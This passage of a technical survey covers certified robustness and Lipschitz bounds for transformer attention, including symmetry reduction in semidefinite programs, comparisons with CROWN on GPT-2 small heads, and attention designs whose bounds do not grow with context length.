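so moving the first token has more than twice the effect of moving the second. A program that treated the two as interchangeable would describe a different network.

Removing the position encodings from a decoder does not restore the symmetry. Irie points to language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers that worked well without them. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* reports that a six-layer model learned three-digit addition almost perfectly both with and without position encodings. No model could learn this task if it ignored the order of the digits.

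Attaching a position to each token, as Castin and colleagues do for masked attention, does not restore the symmetry either. The extended layer no longer depends on the order in which it receives the tokens, so the first condition holds. But each token now has its own fixed position, so no two tokens have the same set of allowed vectors, and the second condition fails.

### Rotary and relative encodings

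Many recent language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by angles proportional to their positions. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score of a query and a key at distance $m$ as

$$s(m)=\mathrm{Re}\sum_r z_r\,e^{\mathrm i m\omega_r},$$

where the numbers $z_r$ depend on the two vectors and the frequencies $\omega_r$ are fixed. Two identical keys at different distances generally receive different scores. Even the last query of a single layer therefore no longer treats its keys as a set.

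The frequencies differ greatly. In a typical setup with a context of 32,768 tokens, Wu and colleagues count more than 5,215 full turns for the fastest component and about a hundredth of a turn for the slowest. A head that used only the slowest components would treat its keys almost alike, but exact symmetry reduction requires it to treat them identically.

#### If the text were a ring

Scores that depend only on distance do not change when the whole text shifts position. This shift would be a reordering of the tokens only if the text formed a ring, with the last token directly before the first. The token part of the moment matrix would then be block circulant, meaning each row of blocks is the row above it shifted by one place.

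Kempf, Goulart and Duncan (2019), in *ADMM for Block Circulant Model Predictive Control*, use this structure to speed up the control of systems made of identical parts in a ring. If $b_0,\dots,b_{n-1}$ are the blocks in the first row, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into $n$ separate blocks:

$$\nu_k=\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}b_l\,e^{2\pi\mathrm i kl/n},\qquad k=0,\dots,n-1 .$$

Each block is $m \times m$, where $m$ is the number of rows per token. The whole matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when none of the blocks has one. For real matrices, most of the blocks form complex conjugate pairs, so checking about half of them is enough.

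Full permutation symmetry is the special case $b_1=\dots=b_{n-1}$. All blocks except $\nu_0$ are then equal, leaving only two distinct blocks. On a ring, the blocks other than $\nu_0$ are usually not all equal. For example, with four scalar tokens and first row $(c_0,c_1,c_2,c_1)$, the eigenvalues are $c_0+2c_1+c_2$, $c_0-2c_1+c_2$ and $c_0-c_2$, which occurs twice.

With GPT-2 small's 193 rows per token, a ring of 1,024 tokens would need about 19 million distinct entries. That is about a thousandth of the number needed without symmetry, but 500 times the number needed with full symmetry, and it would grow in proportion to $n$.

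A real text has two ends, so moving its last token to the front changes that token's distance from its old neighbour from 1 to $n-1$, which changes the score. The same problem occurs in convolutional layers. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) uses the Fourier transform for layers whose inputs wrap around at the edges. If a layer pads the edges with zeros instead, the entries of its matrix still depend only on distance, but the Fourier transform no longer splits the matrix into blocks.

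One symmetry, reversing the order of the text, remains in unmasked attention if the scores depend on distance but not direction, because reversal preserves all distances. This symmetry splits the matrix into two halves and reduces the number of distinct entries only by half.

### A certificate for one prompt

In Ataei's certificates, each token has a ball around its own vector, so two keys can be swapped only if their vectors are identical. In GPT-2, even two copies of a word have different vectors, because their positions differ and, in later layers, because they have attended to different prefixes. Ataei's programs for GPT-2 small therefore have essentially no token symmetry.

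Irregular data usually lacks full symmetry. *Fastest Mixing Markov Chain on Graphs with Symmetries* (Boyd, Diaconis and colleagues, 2007) notes that, with probability one, a suitably defined random graph has no symmetry, although many graphs in engineering have a great deal. The paper's method also works with partial symmetry, using one variable for each orbit of edges.

#### Counting blocks for groups of tokens

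Suppose a head has no mask or position encodings, and its 1,024 input tokens consist of 700 copies of one vector, 300 of a second and 24 of a third. The certificate concerns the output at one of the 24, so that token is the query, and the other tokens' keys form groups of 700, 300 and 23.

The smallest version of this structure has two pairs of scalar tokens and no query:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&e&e\\b&a&e&e\\e&e&c&d\\e&e&d&c\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\quad\text{exactly when}\quad a\ge b,\quad c\ge d,\quad\begin{pmatrix}a+b&2e\\2e&c+d\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

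Each pair contributes a condition on the difference between its two tokens, and the remaining condition joins the averages of the pairs.

The same happens with larger groups. Each group of at least two keys contributes one block of side 193 for the differences among its members. One joint block contains the constant, the query and an average key from each group. With $g$ groups its side is

$$1+193\,(g+1),$$

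the same as for an ungrouped program with $g+1$ keys. In the example, $g=3$ gives a joint block of side 773 and three blocks of side 193. Together they have 355,314 distinct entries, about 55,000 times fewer than without symmetry.

If the certificate covers all 1,024 outputs together and its objective treats the tokens in each group alike, the query rejoins its group. The program then has 13 blocks:

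| Number of blocks | Side | What the blocks contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 589 | the constant, the average coordinates of each group, and the average weights within and between groups |
| 3 | 199 | one group's differences in coordinates and in the weights its tokens give and receive |
| 3 | 2 | what remains of the weights between two groups, in both directions |
| 6 | 1 | what remains of the weights within a group, two blocks for each group |

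These blocks have 233,470 distinct entries in place of $7.8\times10^{11}$. *Invariant semidefinite programs* (2010) describes the general scheme behind such blocks.

Repeated words alone would not reduce memory and solving time enough. If the 1,023 keys besides the query had 400 different vectors, the joint block would still have 77,394 rows. One copy of the block would take 24 gigabytes, and by the cubic extrapolation, solving the program would take about four months.

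#### Splitting cases breaks symmetry on purpose

Ataei tightens a loose certificate by splitting one key's score range in half and certifying each half separately. If that key was interchangeable with others, the split separates it from them and adds a group to the program. Several splits may remove much of the symmetry.

Exact search methods often remove symmetry deliberately. *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* (Zhang, Walz and colleagues, 2023) searches for the graph that gives a trained graph neural network its best output. Every graph appears many times in the search, once for each way of numbering its nodes. The paper adds ordering rules that cut the ways to number one six-node graph from 720 to 4.

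A similar rule could help an attention certificate. When all keys are interchangeable, the program can include the constraint that key 1 has the highest score, because every input can be reordered to satisfy it. This constraint adds one group and excludes symmetric averages of lopsided inputs, which might tighten the bound.

### One larger set for all tokens

Replacing every token's own set with one larger set shared by all tokens can restore the symmetry in a certificate for a particular prompt while keeping the certificate valid. No published work appears to have measured how much this loosens certificates for attention, so the estimates below are new calculations.

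The certificate becomes weaker for two reasons. First, the true worst case rises because the certificate must now cover inputs in which any token replaces any other. For the prompt "The capital of France is", these include a text in which every word is "France". Second, the scores vary over a wider range, which makes the relaxation less accurate.

With a query fixed at 1, two other keys at $-1$ and $1$, and all matrices equal to 1, the output is 0.873. If each of the two keys can move by 0.1, the largest possible output is 0.934. The smallest interval containing both keys' ranges is $[-1.1,\,1.1]$. If each key can take any value in this interval, the range of its score is 11 times as wide, and the largest output is 1.069, so the possible rise is more than three times as large.

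The cost is usually much higher when vectors have many dimensions. If $k$ token vectors have length $\ell$ and are perpendicular to each other, the smallest ball that contains them has radius

$$\ell\,\sqrt{1-\tfrac1k}.$$

For two tokens this is already $0.71\,\ell$, and for a hundred it is $0.995\,\ell$. Ataei's most accurate certificates for GPT-2 small use balls of radius $0.001\,\ell$. Real token vectors are not exactly perpendicular, and only the differences that the head can read matter, so the radius needed could be smaller. But the common ball would have to be hundreds of times smaller than this estimate to match the original radius.

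Ataei measured how much the logarithm of an attention weight could change in GPT-2 small. The median limit was about 240 to 265 times the relative radius, or 0.24 at a radius of $0.001\,\ell$. If the limit kept growing in proportion to the radius, it would be about 170 at $0.71\,\ell$. That radius is far outside the tested range, but the score limits $\kappa$ of 100 or more in pretrained GPT-2 allow changes of this order. The certificate would then barely constrain where the head attends.

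#### Several sets instead of one

A compromise is to sort the tokens into groups and give each group its own common set. Twelve groups and a query produce a joint block with 2,510 rows, the size of the largest program that Ataei timed. A single-position program with twelve groups is therefore feasible at any context length. However, 1,024 different tokens would have to fit into twelve small balls. This could work for inputs with many near-copies, such as blank patches in an image, but hardly for ordinary prose.

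Rotary encodings create another problem. Rotation does not change a key's length, so a centred ball can contain the rotated keys from all positions. But the value vector does not rotate, so the relation between a token's rotated key and its value changes with position. A common set for all positions must therefore let keys and values vary more independently. Ataei shows that a certificate that ignores the link between scores and values has an error proportional to the size of the input change, while the moment program reduces the error to the order of the square of that size.

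Using the common set changes nothing if the claim already covers every text, because a Lipschitz bound on the whole ball of radius $R$ allows each token the same vectors.

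## Can a certificate be made cheaper without symmetry?

A certificate for the output at one position can take less computation even without symmetry. A program with one small matrix condition per key grows linearly with the number of keys $n$, and its gap still has a proved limit. Bounds that rely on sorting can handle a million keys in seconds, and linear bound propagation takes hundredths of a second for a GPT-2 head with five tokens in view, but both are usually less accurate than the program. None of these methods requires interchangeable tokens, so they also work with causal masks, position encodings and certificates for a single prompt.

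### One small condition per key

The score $s_j$ of key $j$ depends only on the query and that key. The attention weight is $a_j=e^{s_j-\tau}$, where the softmax normalizer $\tau=\log\sum_l e^{s_l}$ makes the weights sum to one. Keys affect one another only through $\tau$, so for a fixed query and $\tau$, each key's contribution to the output depends on that key alone.

The full moment matrix still has a variable for every product of coordinates from two different keys, although no score and no part of the output uses these products. Ataei's weaker variant of the relaxation, mentioned earlier, is a sparse version that leaves them out. It has one condition for each key:

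$$X_j=\begin{pmatrix}1&u_i^\top&u_j^\top&a_j\\u_i&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\u_j&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\a_j&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the changes to the query token and to key $j$, and the dots stand for variables that represent their products with each other and with $a_j$.

For GPT-2 small, $X_j$ has $1+192+192+1=386$ rows at any context length. At 1,024 keys, all the small matrices together take about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 156 gigabytes for the full matrix. At a million keys, they take about 600 gigabytes, compared with 149 million gigabytes.

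The saving applies only to programs that read one output. In a program for all outputs, every token is also a query, so every pair of tokens appears in some score and the program needs all their products.

### What the small conditions leave out

A 3×3 example shows when small conditions are as good as a large one. Let the middle row belong to the query and the outer rows to two keys:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&p&x\\p&1&q\\x&q&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

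The 2×2 block for the first key and the query has no negative eigenvalue if $|p|\le1$, and the block for the query and the second key has none if $|q|\le1$. If both conditions hold, setting $x=pq$ gives the whole matrix a determinant of $(1-p^2)(1-q^2)\ge0$ and no negative eigenvalue. Checking the two blocks is therefore enough, as long as no other constraint involves $x$.

A theorem by Grone and colleagues, which Majumdar and colleagues cite, extends this to larger matrices. It uses a graph with a point for each row and an edge between two points if the program uses the product of their unknowns. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has an edge between two points that are not neighbours on the cycle. For a chordal graph, it is enough to check the blocks whose points are all connected to one another. In attention, each of these blocks contains the constant, the query,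 one key and that key's weight.

Any loss of accuracy in the sparse version therefore comes only from dropping the full program's constraints on the missing products, which are part of the sum and nonnegativity conditions described earlier. Ataei did not measure this loss. The proved limit on the gap still holds because its proof uses only the small matrices.

#### The same idea in feed-forward networks

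Xue and colleagues used the corresponding theorem to derive their equivalent set of smaller conditions for LipSDP. If the nonzero entries of a matrix follow a chordal pattern, the matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of matrices with no negative eigenvalue, each nonzero only within one block. In LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron, each block covers two neighbouring layers. For the largest network they tested, which had 50 layers of up to 50 neurons, the original matrix has 2,452 rows and no block has more than 100. Their version was much faster than the original for networks with more than 20 layers.

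The layers of a feed-forward network form a chain, but the keys of an attention head form a star around the query, so every small matrix contains the query's 193 × 193 block, which includes the constant. The copies of this block must agree. With 1,024 keys, this adds about 19 million equality constraints if the solver treats the matrices separately. Majumdar and colleagues warn that such constraints can cancel the savings. Some solvers avoid them by working with the chordal structure directly.

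### Sorting instead of solving

Ataei's fast certificate needs no matrix condition. It uses an interval for each score to derive an interval for each attention weight. It then assigns each key its largest possible value along the chosen output direction and finds the weights that maximize the output.

The search starts with the weights at the midpoints of the score intervals. It then moves weight from the keys with the lowest values to those with the highest, keeping each weight within its interval. If the widest score interval has width $\Delta$, the search has to move at most $\Delta/4$ of the total weight, because the softmax cannot change by more than that. This greedy procedure solves the linear program exactly and, like sorting, takes time proportional to $n\log n$.

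The 1.4 seconds reported earlier for a million keys does not include the time to find the score intervals. The small SDPs that compute them take a fraction of a second per key. At a tenth of a second each, a million keys would take about 28 hours on one machine, although the computations can run in parallel. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives intervals almost immediately, but at the radii tested on GPT-2 small they were a median of 3.3 times as wide as the SDP intervals.

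#### The best bound from score intervals alone

The greedy certificate can combine weights that no single set of scores can produce together. Suppose three keys have fixed values $-1$, 0 and 1, and each score can lie anywhere between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The top key's largest weight, 0.379, requires the middle key's score to be low, while the bottom key's smallest weight, 0.290, requires it to be high. The greedy certificate uses both weights and returns 0.0887, but the true maximum is 0.0687.

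*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes this maximum exactly. As one score increases with the others fixed, the output always rises, always falls, or stays constant, so the maximum can be reached with every score at one end of its interval. This leaves $2^n$ combinations for $n$ keys. But the best choice always raises the scores of the keys with the highest values and lowers the rest, so after sorting the keys by value, only $n+1$ candidates remain. The method also takes time proportional to $n\log n$, and with the same intervals its bound is never looser than the greedy one.

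They added the method to CROWN, a widely used verifier, and tested it on small attention models that classify images of handwritten digits. When the models had to tell 0 from 1 and each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that they could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8% for a model with 16 tokens and from 46.5% to 92.5% for one with 49 tokens. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. On clothing images and a complete block with a perceptron, it rose from 5.6% to 14.0%.

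Given only score intervals and fixed values, no valid method can do better. In real attention, however, a key's value changes with its score, and score intervals do not describe that connection.

### Exact answers for a fixed query

If the query cannot change, Ataei can compute the true worst case, including this connection. The output is a ratio, $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, where $h_j$ is the value of key $j$ along the chosen direction. It can reach a number $\lambda$ exactly when

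$$\max\;\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)\;\ge\;0 .$$

With a fixed query, each term of the sum depends on only one key, so the solver can maximize the terms separately. The maximum of the sum falls as $\lambda$ rises, and it reaches zero when $\lambda$ equals the worst case.

In the earlier example, the query is fixed at 1 and two other keys, at $-1$ and $1$, can each move by 0.1. At $\lambda=0.934$, the query's own term is 0.18. The upper key's term is largest at 1.1, where it is 0.50, and the lower key's term is largest at $-1.1$, where it is $-0.68$. The three terms sum to zero, so 0.934 is the largest possible output.

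The lower key moves down even though this lowers its value, because the drop in its attention weight matters more. The method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi would combine this key's small weight at $-1.1$ with its larger value at $-0.9$. No input produces this combination, and the resulting bound is 0.945.

With tokens of dimension eight, the exact solver took 0.11 seconds for ten keys and 115 seconds for ten thousand. Its time grows linearly, so a million keys would take about three hours. For a GPT-2 head, the median time was 0.13 seconds.

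It is realistic to assume a fixed query when an attacker can change a document but not the question that follows it, but only in the first attention layer. After that layer, the question tokens' vectors contain information from the document, so they can change too.

### An error limit without the context length

For a query that can change, Ataei calls the greedy certificate first-order and the moment program second-order, because their gaps shrink like $\rho$ and $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the allowed input changes. The range over which the output can vary is also proportional to $\rho$, so as $\rho$ shrinks, a first-order certificate can keep overshooting by the same fraction of that range, while the fraction falls to zero for a second-order certificate.

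The gap of the greedy certificate is at most $\Delta r_v$, where $r_v$ is half the range of the values along the chosen direction. Any method that uses only score intervals and value ranges has a first-order gap on some inputs, including the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi. The moment program does better because its matrix connects each key's weight with the change in its value. In its simplest form, the limit on its gap is

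$$r_v\Big((2+\eta)\,\tfrac{\Delta^2}{2}\,e^{\Delta}+\eta\Big)+\nu\sinh\Delta .$$

Here $\eta$ bounds the part of a score that comes from changing the query and a key together, and $\nu$ is the most that a change to a key can move its value. For small changes, $\Delta$ and $\nu$ are proportional to $\rho$, and $\eta$ is proportional to $\rho^2$. The bound also holds for the sparse version.

The context length $n$ does not appear in the formula because attention weights always sum to one. Each weight stays between $e^{-\Delta}$ and $e^{\Delta}$ times its value at the midpoint scores, so the widths of all the weight intervals add up to at most $e^{\Delta}-e^{-\Delta}$, however many keys there are. But $n$ can still matter indirectly, because the widest score interval determines $\Delta$, and more keys give more chances for a wide one.

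### Accuracy on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested both certificates on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token visible to the head could move within a ball around its normalized vector, whose radius was a fixed percentage of the vector's length. The certificates bounded the output along the direction of the head's original output. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's range of motion. The true worst case was unknown, so Ataei measured the gaps from the largest output a local search found.

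| Radius | Tokens in view | Greedy certificate | Full moment program | Heads and prompts with a gap of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 20.5% | 0.93% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 5 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 23.3% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 5, 9 and 13 | 32.2% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 5, 9 and 13 | 34.9% | 21.2% | 24% |

The moment program's results, in the last column, match the theory closely. When the radius doubled, its gap grew about fourfold, compared with about twofold for the greedy certificate.

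With the query fixed, the exact solver computed the true worst case. The moment program's median gap from this value was 0.4% at a radius of 0.2% and 4.8% at a radius of 2%. These gaps are errors of the relaxation itself and do not depend on how well a search performed.

At a radius of 1%, the median gap of the moment program was 9.8% with five tokens in view and 13.5% when the positions with 9 and 13 tokens are included. This suggests that the gap grows with context length, but the longer contexts also involved different query tokens, which may explain part of the increase.

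### Why wide score intervals are a problem

The chord that limits each attention weight in the moment program is accurate only over a narrow interval. For a weight between 0.1 and 0.8, it allows 0.509 where the true weight is 0.337. The program can use this extra weight to raise the output.

The error formula shows the same effect. With a fixed query, $\eta$ is zero. At $\Delta=0.1$, the first part of the formula is about 1% of $r_v$. At $\Delta=1$, it is $2.7\,r_v$, which is more than the range of the values, so the guarantee is worthless, though the certificate itself may still be useful.

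At a radius of only 1%, the interval for the logarithm of at least one attention weight was between 1 and 8 wide in 94% of the GPT-2 tests. Ataei found that all methods were loose in this range on artificial heads, where several keys competed for attention. On random heads with three keys, the moment program was 125 times tighter than the greedy certificate when the interval was 0.05 wide, but only 1.6 times tighter when it was 8 wide.

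If one key's score stays far above the others, wide intervals matter less, because nearly all the weight must remain on that key. But the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, $n$. To guarantee a greedy gap below 1% of $r_v$, the lead must be about 8.5 with 13 keys and 19.8 with a million. Only two of 6,480 tests on GPT-2 had a key with any guaranteed lead.

Splitting the score intervals reduces the gap but takes more computation. On one prompt with five tokens in view, using up to 24 SDP solves per head reduced the median gap at a radius of 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%. The number of splits needed could rise steeply with the number of competing keys, and the hardness result for two tokens rules out an efficient method that is tight on every head.

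### Relaxing one operation at a time

Linear bound propagation avoids SDPs. CROWN bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions and substitutes these backwards through the network until the output has bounds that are linear in the input. A variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the linear functions to tighten the final bounds.

Ataei ran CROWN and α-CROWN on GPT-2 heads with five tokens in view. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The moment-program certificate took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. The table gives median gaps as a percentage of the output's range of motion and as a multiple of the moment program's gap.

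| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | CROWN, times larger | α-CROWN, times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| fixed | 0.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| varying | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| varying | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 11.8 | 9.8 |
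| varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 22.2 | 17.5 |

The moment program was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. CROWN was more accurate than the greedy certificate at radii of 0.1% and 0.2%, so it is still a good choice for very small changes. The greedy certificate was better with a varying query and a radius of 0.5% or more.

CROWN loses accuracy because it bounds each operation separately. For example, the sum $\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_m^2$ is at most 1 when the vector $\delta$ has length at most 1. CROWN bounds each $\delta_i^2$ from above by a straight line, with $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-1$ and 1. A line that lies above $\delta_i^2$ at both ends of this interval must be at least 1 in the middle, so adding $m$ such lines gives a bound of at least $m$, whatever their slopes. A moment program gives the exact maximum of 1 because it constrains all the squares together through a single matrix.

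For the variance inside GPT-2 small's LayerNorm, this effect alone produces an error factor of 767. Ataei also examined the curved part of whole GPT-2 blocks, meaning what remains after subtracting the best linear approximation at the original input. The sum of the operations' separate maxima was a median of 140 times the true maximum. At the two smallest radii, CROWN's bound was between 1.3 and 2.3 times this sum, so treating the operations separately explains most of its looseness there. More tuning didn't help on single heads, where up to 500 steps of α-CROWN changed its median gap relative to the moment program's by less than 0.1%.

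### Better planes for products

Two verifiers from 2026 improve how bound propagation handles the products in attention. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between $-1$ and 1, two planes lie above their product:

$$xy\le 1+x-y\qquad\text{and}\qquad xy\le 1-x+y .$$

Both planes overshoot by 1 on average. But at $x=1$, $y=-1$, the first gives 3 and the second gives the exact value, $-1$. At $x=-1$, $y=1$, the first is exact and the second gives 3. The better plane therefore depends on where the worst input lies. A verifier by Shi and colleagues (2020) always uses the same plane.

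Huang, Wei and colleagues (*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, 2026) blend the two planes, choosing the proportions by gradient descent for each verification task. They tested models with up to three attention layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, and let one word's vector change. For three-layer models, the average certified Euclidean radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp reviews and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Their methods beat the fixed plane in more than 85% of cases, but took up to 100 seconds per check instead of 21. Their second method, which uses tangent planes to curved bounds, sometimes did worse than the fixed plane.

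Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the smaller of the two planes at each point. With $f$ and $g$ for the planes, this is

$$\min(f,g)=f-\mathrm{ReLU}(f-g).$$

Keeping both planes for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. The minimum can instead be written with a ReLU, a function with many known linear bounds. A simple rule can then pick a plane, or an optimizer can tune the bound. In 1,400 tasks on ten models, these methods were more precise than the fixed plane in most cases and somewhat slower.

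The two approaches are closely related, because inserting the standard lower bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge tz$, for any $t$ between 0 and 1, gives $(1-t)f+tg$, a blend of the same two planes. Every blend equals 1 at $x=y=0$, where the true product is 0. Tuning can therefore make a bound tighter towards the corners, but it cannot remove the error at the centre. Ataei's theorem shows that this error adds up over all the products in a head.

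## Can attention be redesigned so that its bound does not grow?

Yes, several designs have a Frobenius bound that does not depend on the context length $n$, but they all limit how strongly one token can influence many outputs. No design can avoid this. Suppose that moving one token by a small distance $\delta$ moves all $n$ outputs by $s\delta$. The output change then has Frobenius norm $s\sqrt n\,\delta$, so a layer with Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

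$$s\;\le\;\frac{L}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $L=10$ and a million tokens, $s$ is at most 0.01, whereas standard attention reaches $s=1$ when every query puts all its weight on the same token. L2 attention no longer requires the inputs to lie in a ball, but its Frobenius bound still grows with $n$. In the max-over-tokens norm, a fixed bound does not conflict with a large $s$, and inequality (2) already gives standard attention a bound that does not depend on $n$.

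### Dividing the layer by its bound

The simplest remedy is to divide the layer's output by a proved bound on its Lipschitz constant, which makes the new constant at most 1. Castin and colleagues consider this promising when the sequence length is fixed, as in vision transformers, which cut every image into the same number of patches. They did not train a model this way.

For $\|V\|=1$, $\kappa=100$ and 196 tokens, inequality (1) gives a divisor of 1,514, so no output can be longer than $R/1514$. A later matrix can scale the output back up, but that matrix's norm multiplies the certificate for the whole network.

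If the length varies, a single divisor must be large enough for the longest text. That divisor is about 101,100 for a million tokens but only 1,110 for 100 tokens, so a layer built for the longer text shrinks the shorter text's outputs 91 times more than necessary. The mean-field bound covers every length, but Castin and colleagues warn that dividing by it would dramatically reduce expressive power on shorter inputs.

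A divisor that depends on the length of the text conflicts with a causal mask, because each new token would change all earlier outputs. A causal model can instead divide output $i$ by $\sqrt i$. If all queries attend to token 1 and it moves by $\delta$, the squares of the output changes then add up to $\delta^2(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$. With these divisors, the proof of inequality (1) gives

$$\|V\|\Big((1+\kappa)\sqrt{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n}+\kappa\Big).$$

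For $\|V\|=1$ and $\kappa=100$, the bound is 483 at a million tokens. It still grows, but only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, and the output at position one million is a thousand times weaker than in standard attention.

### Rows and columns that both sum to one

In Sinkhorn attention, both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix $P$ sum to one. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann. Permutation matrices only reorder the tokens, which preserves the Frobenius norm, so $\|P\|\le1$. With the weights held fixed, the layer cannot amplify a change in its input by more than a factor of $\|V\|$.

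The weights also react to the change. In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, the layer scales its scores so that none exceeds $B$ in absolute value, and the proof combines three facts:

- No weight exceeds $e^{4B}/(n-1+e^{4B})$, and a change to the score matrix changes the weight matrix by at most this factor.
- A token change of Frobenius norm 1 can change the $n\times n$ score matrix by an amount of order $\sqrt n$.
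- The matrix of all values can have a norm of order $\sqrt n$.

The two factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel the $n$ in the first denominator, which explains the factor $1+2Be^{4B}$ in the bound given earlier. This factor is 110 at $B=1$, about 5 billion at $B=5$, and about $10^{176}$ at $B=100$. For scores as large as those in pretrained GPT-2 and BERT, the guarantee would be useless at any context length.

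#### Removing the exponential

A sharper argument removes the factor $e^{4B}$. Let the tokens move by small amounts $\epsilon_i$, and let $u_{ij}$ be the resulting changes in the scores. Sinkhorn weights have the form $P_{ij}=e^{s_{ij}+f_i+g_j}$, where $f_i$ and $g_j$ do the rescaling. Weight $P_{ij}$ therefore changes by $P_{ij}h_{ij}$, where $h_{ij}$ is $u_{ij}$ plus a correction for row $i$ and one for column $j$. Since the rows and columns still sum to one,

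$$\sum_jP_{ij}h_{ij}=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_iP_{ij}h_{ij}=0 .$$

These conditions make $h$ an orthogonal projection of $u$, with $P_{ij}$ as the weight of each entry. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}h_{ij}^2\;\le\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}u_{ij}^2 .$$

Each $|u_{ij}|$ is at most $\|A\|R\,(\|\epsilon_i\|+\|\epsilon_j\|)$. Because rows and columns both sum to one, the root of the right side is at most $2\|A\|R$ times the Frobenius norm of the token change. The values have length at most $\|V\|R$, so the changing weights contribute at most $2\kappa\|V\|$. Adding the contribution of the moving values gives

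$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\|V\|\,(1+2\kappa). \tag{5}$$

For $\|V\|=1$ and $\kappa=100$, this bound is 201 at every context length. Standard attention has the same bound in the max-over-tokens norm, but Sinkhorn attention also has it in the Frobenius norm.

In return, each token can receive a total weight of only 1 from all queries. If 1,000 queries need the same fact, they can give its token an average weight of at most 0.1%. Attention sinks also become impossible, so a head with nothing relevant to read must put its weight elsewhere. The bound also assumes exact rescaling, but a program that stops after a few rounds leaves row or column sums slightly different from 1.

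### Causal models

Sinkhorn attention does not work under a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so $P_{11}=1$. The first column must also sum to one, so no other token can attend to token 1. The second token can then attend only to itself, and the same argument applies to every later token. The only causal matrix whose rows and columns all sum to one is the identity, which mixes no tokens. The length-free theorem therefore covers unmasked attention.

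A weaker rule that limits only the column sums still allows attention to mix information across tokens. For example, let tokens 1 and 2 attend to token 1, tokens 3 and 4 to token 2, and so on. Token 1,000 then attends to token 500, every column sum is at most 2, and the norm is only $\sqrt2$. But a causal model would have to limit the total weight each token receives without information about how many later queries should attend to it.

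*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* also proves a length-free bound for a causal alternative to attention, the gated state-space model. This model reads the tokens in order and updates a state $h$:

$$h_k=\alpha_k\odot h_{k-1}+Vz_k ,$$

where $z_k$ is the normalized token and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of the gate $\alpha_k$ depend on the token but never exceed some $\rho<1$. A change to the state therefore shrinks by at least the factor $\rho$ at each step, and its effects on all later states add up to at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its size. With $W$ for the output matrix, the bound is

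$$\frac{\|W\|\,\|V\|}{1-\rho}\Big(1+\frac{g}{4(1-\rho)}\Big),$$

where $g$ combines the largest possible token length with the largest row norm of the gate matrix. The same proof extends, with other constants, to models such as Mamba, whose writing and reading of the state also depend on the input.

The model achieves this bound by letting each token's direct contribution to the state decay. With $\rho=0.99$, at most 0.004% of that contribution remains after 1,000 steps. For about 37% to remain after $n$ steps, $\rho$ must be about $1-1/n$. The first factor then grows like $n$, and the whole bound can grow like $n^2$, much faster than the bound for standard attention.

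### Sliding windows

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to itself and the $w-1$ tokens before it. At most $w$ queries can then read any one token, so no column of $P$ sums to more than $w$. Inequality (1) becomes

$$\mathrm{Lip}\;\le\;\|V\|\,\big((1+\kappa)\sqrt w+\kappa\big).$$

For $w=512$, $\|V\|=1$ and $\kappa=100$ this is about 2,390 at any context length. The design works with a causal mask and needs no rescaling. It also stops the semidefinite program for one output from growing with context length. With GPT-2 small's dimensions and a window of 512 keys, the program's matrix has 98,817 rows. One copy of the matrix still takes 39 gigabytes, and the cubic extrapolation used earlier gives a solve time of about nine months.

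A single layer cannot use tokens outside its window, but stacking layers extends the range. Layer 2 attends to vectors that already contain information from their own windows in layer 1, so after $D$ layers an output can depend on $D(w-1)+1$ tokens. With $w=512$, twelve layers cover 6,133 tokens, and a network would need 1,957 layers to cover a million.

The sensitivity travels the same way. If the attention weights stay fixed, the combined effect of $D$ layers is a product of row-stochastic matrices, which is again row-stochastic. Each of its columns has at most $D(w-1)+1$ nonzero entries, so its norm is at most

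$$\sqrt{D(w-1)+1}.$$

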